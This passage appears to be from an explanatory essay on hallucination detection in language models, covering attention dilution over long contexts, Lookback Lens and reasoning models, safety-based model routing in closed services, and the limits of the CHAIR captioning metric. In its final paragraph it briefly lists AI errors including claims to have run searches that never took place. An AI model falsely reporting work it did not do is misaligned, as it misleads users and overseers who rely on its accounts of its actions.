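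Astra's score is consistent with the proof that attention must eventually spread too thinly. Astra may have learned gaps between attention scores that are large enough for a million tokens, or its attention may not use an ordinary softmax over the whole text. OpenAI's score isn't enough to tell which. It does make dilution an unlikely explanation for Astra's mistakes in simple lookups from short documents, though combining facts from many places in a text could still be harder.

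Reasoning models also complicate the measurement of attention. A reasoning model might copy the right date from a contract into its reasoning, then attend to that reasoning when it writes the final answer. Lookback Lens might flag this correct answer because the model attended little to the contract while writing it. If the model copied the date incorrectly, a detector would need to catch the error in the reasoning, hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer. This would require new training data with labels for the reasoning as well as the answer.

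Users of a closed service can't try this, and can't always be sure which model they are measuring. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system could pass a message to the older Claude Opus 4.8 if it flagged the message for safety. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A published score may therefore come from a combination of models, whereas a detector like Lookback Lens has to match a particular one.

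The developers have the weights and know which model produced each answer, so they could run these detectors themselves. Outside researchers can instead test the detectors on the largest open-weight models. Those results would be more informative than another test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, particularly if the models had the same kind of post-training and reasoning as a commercial assistant.

The captioning results are the hardest to apply to current products. CHAIR only detects objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain, so a method could halve the number of these objects without reducing misread invoice figures, false court citations or claims to have run searches that never took place. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B also invent objects much less often than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which leaves fewer of these errors to correct.
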